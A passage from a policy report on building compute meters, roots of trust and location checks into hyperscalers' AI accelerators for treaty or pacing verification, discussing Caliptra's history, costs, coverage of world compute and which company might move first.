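The hyperscaler writes most of its accelerators' firmware, but a design partner that supplied part of the chip may also have supplied that part's firmware. Google might therefore need Broadcom's help with some functions. Whoever supplied the second root of trust would also have to agree, and probably Google's larger tenants would too.

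Meta's ordinary firmware releases reach all its MTIA chips in 18 days, so installing a new function could be much quicker than writing and testing it. Introducing a new board takes longer than updating firmware. Google announced the TPU 8tx, which uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, seven months after the 8t, and expects to offer the 8tx in 2027. A company that started on a new board in early 2027 might therefore have it in use during 2028.

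There is little published evidence on cost. O'Gara and colleagues list cost and lead time among the questions that still need research. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the few figures. It describes a prototype of its proposed sealed checking hardware, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. The AI processor accounts for most of that, so the checking parts must cost less than $2,500. For a $25,000 accelerator, $2,500 would be 10% of the price, far more than the $10 or $50 in the earlier examples. But a prototype's cost is a poor guide to the price of a million units, and this prototype was not meant to meet all the proposal's security requirements.

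### Changes to the chip itself

A new chip could contain a meter that keeps counting when confidential mode turns off the ordinary performance counters, and a root of trust that signs the total. It could also encrypt its links to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could prove which accelerators are working together and, if a regulator required it, limit how many can do so.

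The design partner would have to fit these circuits into the chip, and the factory would have to put a secret key into each chip without anyone copying it. A decision in January 2027 would lead to production in early 2029, given the two-year lead time Meta describes. The last column below is only an estimate based on that lead time.

| Company | Main design partners | Chips probably too far along to change | First likely chance for a new circuit |
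|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom, MediaTek | Eighth-generation TPUs | The next TPU generation with an open design, about 2029 |
| Amazon | Marvell, Alchip | Trainium3SR, Trainium4 | A successor to Trainium4, about 2029 |
| Microsoft | Marvell | Maia 300 | A successor to Maia 300, about 2029 |
| Meta | Broadcom | MTIA 450 and 500 | A successor to MTIA 500, perhaps 2028 |

Meta might be faster because it builds its chips from interchangeable parts and could replace only one of them. Broadcom works on both TPU and MTIA, and Marvell works on both Trainium and Maia. If both companies had a tested meter to offer, it could reach all four chip families without four separate development projects. Neither has an obvious reason to develop one until a customer asks.

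More ambitious hardware would take longer to develop. Petrie and colleagues expect their sealed design to take several years of research and development. They are confident that some version is feasible, but not that it can be secure enough without making the chips much less economical.

Starting late would matter less than one might expect, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, and every new chip had the feature from a certain date, the share of capacity covered after t years would be

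1 − 3.3^(−t)

Coverage would reach 70% after one year and 91% after two. It would rise more slowly if growth slowed or if only some designers took part.

### How Caliptra began and what it does

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that a designer can build into a processor, an accelerator or a storage controller. It is the best test so far of whether a security function can spread from hyperscalers to the companies that sell them chips.

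SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the Caliptra project launched in October 2022, traces the project to demands from buyers. Microsoft and Google each wanted a root of trust in their own chips and their suppliers' chips, but in different forms. AMD, which had to satisfy both, proposed that they agree on a single form. Nvidia joined soon afterwards.

Caliptra's signed measurements cover a chip's settings as well as its firmware, according to the specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2024), an open-hardware group that now hosts the project. These settings include debugging functions that would let an operator read a tenant's unencrypted data, so a verifier could learn whether they were switched on.

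The circuit takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter, or 0.06% of the area of Meta's MTIA 2i, and starts in less than 0.2 seconds. The newer Caliptra 2.1 adds functions such as firmware recovery. *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025), reports that the full version has about 1.64 million logic gates, the basic circuits of a chip. The design therefore uses very little silicon, though engineers still have to integrate and test it.

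Caliptra does not measure location or the amount of computation, and its founders would probably resist adding a meter to it. SemiAnalysis quotes Bryan Kelly of Microsoft, who warns that good security technologies get weaker when companies keep adding other functions to them. The specification allows Caliptra to sign on behalf of other components, so a designer could place the meter elsewhere on the chip and have Caliptra sign the total.

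A treaty inspector would find other gaps in Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance excludes two things from the design's scope: attacks that involve opening up the chip, and factory security when keys are put into the chips. Caliptra also lets both a chip's manufacturer and its owner approve the firmware. That is a useful check when Microsoft buys a processor from AMD, but Google both designs and owns its TPUs, so both approvals would come from Google.

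### Whether buyers made suppliers adopt it

After talking to engineers at the launch, SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the computing, networking and storage controller chips that suppliers sold them. It didn't name the engineers, and it is unclear whether either company ever wrote the requirement into its contracts. The buyers' demands started the project, but there is little evidence that a purchasing rule then led to its adoption.

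Adoption of Caliptra has also been slower than planned. Google and Microsoft were aiming to include it in their own chips in 2024. In April 2024, when the first version was ready, Dark Reading (2024) reported that chips containing it would start to appear in 2026. The CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning the companies have scheduled it for future designs.

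Few companies say which of their products contain Caliptra. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, says it has integrated Caliptra into one of them. Google Cloud says Caliptra helps protect TPU firmware but does not say which generations use it. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" without naming a product. It is unclear whether any Maia chip or any AMD or Nvidia accelerator on sale at the end of 2026 contains it. Even though Caliptra is a small, free circuit backed by four large companies, it took about four years to get from announcement to products.

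Large buyers should still be able to influence Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for about 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each. Google and Microsoft together provide more than three times as much revenue as all of Nvidia's customers headquartered in China. If both asked for a location check, Nvidia would have to take the request seriously.

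Google and Amazon could not easily stop buying Nvidia chips. Epoch thinks they are unlikely to cut their purchases sharply, because many cloud customers want Nvidia chips and would go elsewhere for them. Nvidia could also sell any chips they refuse to other buyers. Google and Amazon could probably get Nvidia to add a feature that costs it a few cents and upsets nobody, but they would have more trouble getting one that other customers dislike.

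A common standard gives them another way to apply pressure. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so Google and Microsoft could add a function with AMD's support even if Nvidia voted against it. Nvidia could still leave the new version out of its chips, unless its customers insisted.

### How much of the world's computing power this would cover

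Even if Google adopted every feature described above on its TPUs, most of the world's AI computing power would remain unverified. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, or 25% of the world total. Almost 4 million of these are TPUs, or about 20% of the total. Summing the median estimates in Epoch's sales data, which end partway through the last quarter of 2025, gives shares of about 17% for TPUs, 10% for Amazon's chips and 63% for Nvidia's.

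The Amazon figure is the least certain because Epoch AI has less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in those for any other designer. Epoch AI also says that Nvidia supplied most of Amazon's AI computing power, which would put Amazon's own chips below about 6% of the world total. The data exclude Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA because, according to Epoch AI, those companies produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

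The figures in the Nvidia column below are each company's share of Nvidia's data center revenue multiplied by Nvidia's 63% share of world computing power. They are rough estimates because they use revenue as a proxy for computing power and the revenue shares cover only 2025.

| Company | In-house accelerators, share of world AI computing power | Its Nvidia chips, share of world AI computing power |
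|---|---|---|
| Google | 17–20% | about 6% |
| Amazon | 5–10% | about 6% |
| Microsoft | not counted, small | about 13% |
| Meta | not counted, small | about 8% |
| All four | 22–30% | about 33% |

A scheme limited to in-house accelerators would cover less than a third of the world's AI computing power. It would leave out at least as much computing power that the same four companies have in other chips. It would cover very little of the computing power at Microsoft and Meta.

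The gap would be easy to exploit. Google's chips other than TPUs amount to more than a million H100 equivalents. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at its 8-bit peak, so at 40% of peak a million of them would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in

10^26 ÷ (10^6 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 125,000 seconds

or about 35 hours. No company would put all those chips on one training run, but a tenth of them would need only two weeks. A meter on every TPU would record none of this.

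An agreement that covered TPUs and Trainium would include much of Google's and Anthropic's work but barely affect their competitors OpenAI, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI. By Epoch's median estimates, those three used 3.4 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that the five leading developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rely mainly on Nvidia.

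Verification would help far more if it included every accelerator that large cloud companies own, including those designed by other companies. Epoch AI estimates that the four hyperscalers and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This favors the two earlier stages, because records and network equipment can cover all of a company's chips, including those from Nvidia, while a circuit in a TPU covers only the TPU.

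The remaining 29% would still matter. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they can, an agreement would have to cover small sites as well.

### Objections to going first

No customer pays for treaty verification, but supporters of early adoption can argue that customers already pay for much of the hardware it needs, since the root of trust that protects a bank's data can also sign a meter reading. The extra cost is the meter, which a company might accept as insurance against a future law.

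Suppose a $10 meter goes into a million chips, for a total of $10 million. Without it, a later law might force the company to switch those chips off for a month while it found another way to comply. If each chip earns $5,000 a year, that month would cost about $417 million. The meter would then be worth buying if the chance of such a law were above

$10 million ÷ $417 million ≈ 2.4%

These figures are invented, and the calculation depends on the law applying to old chips. If lawmakers exempted old chips, the company would have gained nothing for its money. The insurance argument may justify a cheap circuit that stays switched off, but it hardly justifies an expensive enclosure.

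A company that goes first may also lose customers to rivals. This risk is greater for Google than it was a few years ago because it now sells TPUs. Google can limit the loss by starting with its own Gemini work, where it has no TPU customers to lose. Going first also has an advantage. Caliptra's four founders control its technical decisions, while Amazon and Meta have no vote. Similarly, a company that built the first accepted meter could help decide what the meter reveals about the company's customers.

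Critics can also say that chips kept in their owners' buildings are not the ones being smuggled. For an export authority, this objection is mostly right. The April article from Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024, about 0.5% of a world total of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents. None of those were TPUs from Google's own data centers. The objection is weaker for the TPUs Google sells, and it doesn't apply to a treaty, because a rival state would worry most about the companies that own most of the computing power.

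A more serious difficulty is that verification would also have to cover Chinese hardware. Washington would not accept limits on American companies if it could not check Chinese ones. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI computing power, at least by rated speed. A verification feature only on TPUs and Nvidia chips would therefore miss a large and growing part of the hardware American inspectors would want to check.

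American companies can still build verification features first, since a treaty doesn't need identical chips on both sides. A design that both sides can inspect would help. Anyone may integrate Caliptra, and ABI Research lists Futurewei, Huawei's research company in the United States, among the core members of the CHIPS Alliance. That does not mean Huawei uses Caliptra or has a say in its design. China would also have little reason to accept a standard on which only four American companies can vote. One possible solution, from Petrie and colleagues, is a chip that accepts new rules only after an agreed number of parties have signed them. If that number required signatures from both countries, neither could change the rules alone. Huawei would still have to build something similar, which Google cannot arrange.

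### Demand from proposals to pace AI

Calls in 2026 to pace AI development could create demand for verification features, which now lack a customer. A company that agrees to slow down loses out if its rivals secretly carry on. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable evidence of compliance can ease the fear of this happening. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that two states may be unable to reach an agreement they would both prefer if neither can check the other's compliance.

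Demand for verification features on chips depends on what the companies promise. If they promise to delay a product, anyone can see whether they have released it. If they promise to give outside evaluators access, the evaluators need desks, accounts and permission to ask questions. But a limit on the computation in a training run, or on the growth of each company's chip fleet, would create direct demand for features that meter computation or count chips.

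Even then, the first demand would probably be for reports. American companies that made such an agreement among themselves could hire an auditor and write penalties into a contract. They might accept company records as evidence, as an export authority might, but an agreement between the United States and China would need stronger evidence.

Timing is also a reason to start early. If companies agreed on a limit in 2027, a new chip circuit would arrive about two years after the limit took effect. Petrie and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. They thought AI was not yet powerful enough to need strong international rules, but they wanted development of the hardware to begin at once.

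It is unclear whether any of the four hyperscalers has publicly committed to having its computing power verified. A general promise to develop AI more carefully would not give Broadcom a specification to work from. For now, customers who want confidential computing have much more influence on chip designs than people who want slower AI development.

### Which company is most likely to move first

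The ranking below is a judgment. Readiness is how soon a company could produce useful evidence about its in-house accelerators, and motive is how much it would gain from doing so without a legal order.

| Rank | Readiness | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Google |
| 2 | Amazon | Microsoft |
| 3 | Microsoft | Amazon |
| 4 | Meta | Meta |

Google is the most ready because it has the largest in-house fleet, detailed records of it, and a root of trust on the machines that hold its TPUs. It is also building a check on the accelerator into a commercial product, the 8tx. Google has the strongest motive too, because customers who want to run TPUs in other companies' buildings will ask for proof that the chips are genuine, and a location check may help Google comply with export law on the chips it sells abroad. However, its big buyers are also its competitors, so it has more to lose than the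 other companies from a report that reveals what those buyers are doing.

Amazon ranks second on readiness because outsiders can check its Nitro documents more easily than Google's internal evidence. As far as the public record shows, those documents do not yet cover the Trainium chip. Amazon's motive to adopt verification features is weaker than Microsoft's for now, because it is about to enter a market where it needs to avoid annoying buyers, and because the unit that would pay for the features would not benefit from them.

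Microsoft helped found Caliptra and has committed to using it in its own cloud chips, but it has published little about Maia's security. It has few outside Maia customers to lose, and an attestation feature could help it win Anthropic as one. It has also accepted stricter safeguards in return for a licence to export to the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft and Amazon have similarly strong motives to adopt verification features, and Amazon's could become stronger than Microsoft's once its Trainium customers start asking for attestation from the chip.

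Meta comes last on readiness mainly because MTIA's root of trust is not public. It might be the fastest of the four to adopt simple reports, because it has no MTIA tenants to consult and updates its firmware often. Meta would risk little by adopting verification on its own chips, but it currently has almost no incentive to do so, because no customer would pay for the feature and no licence depends on it.
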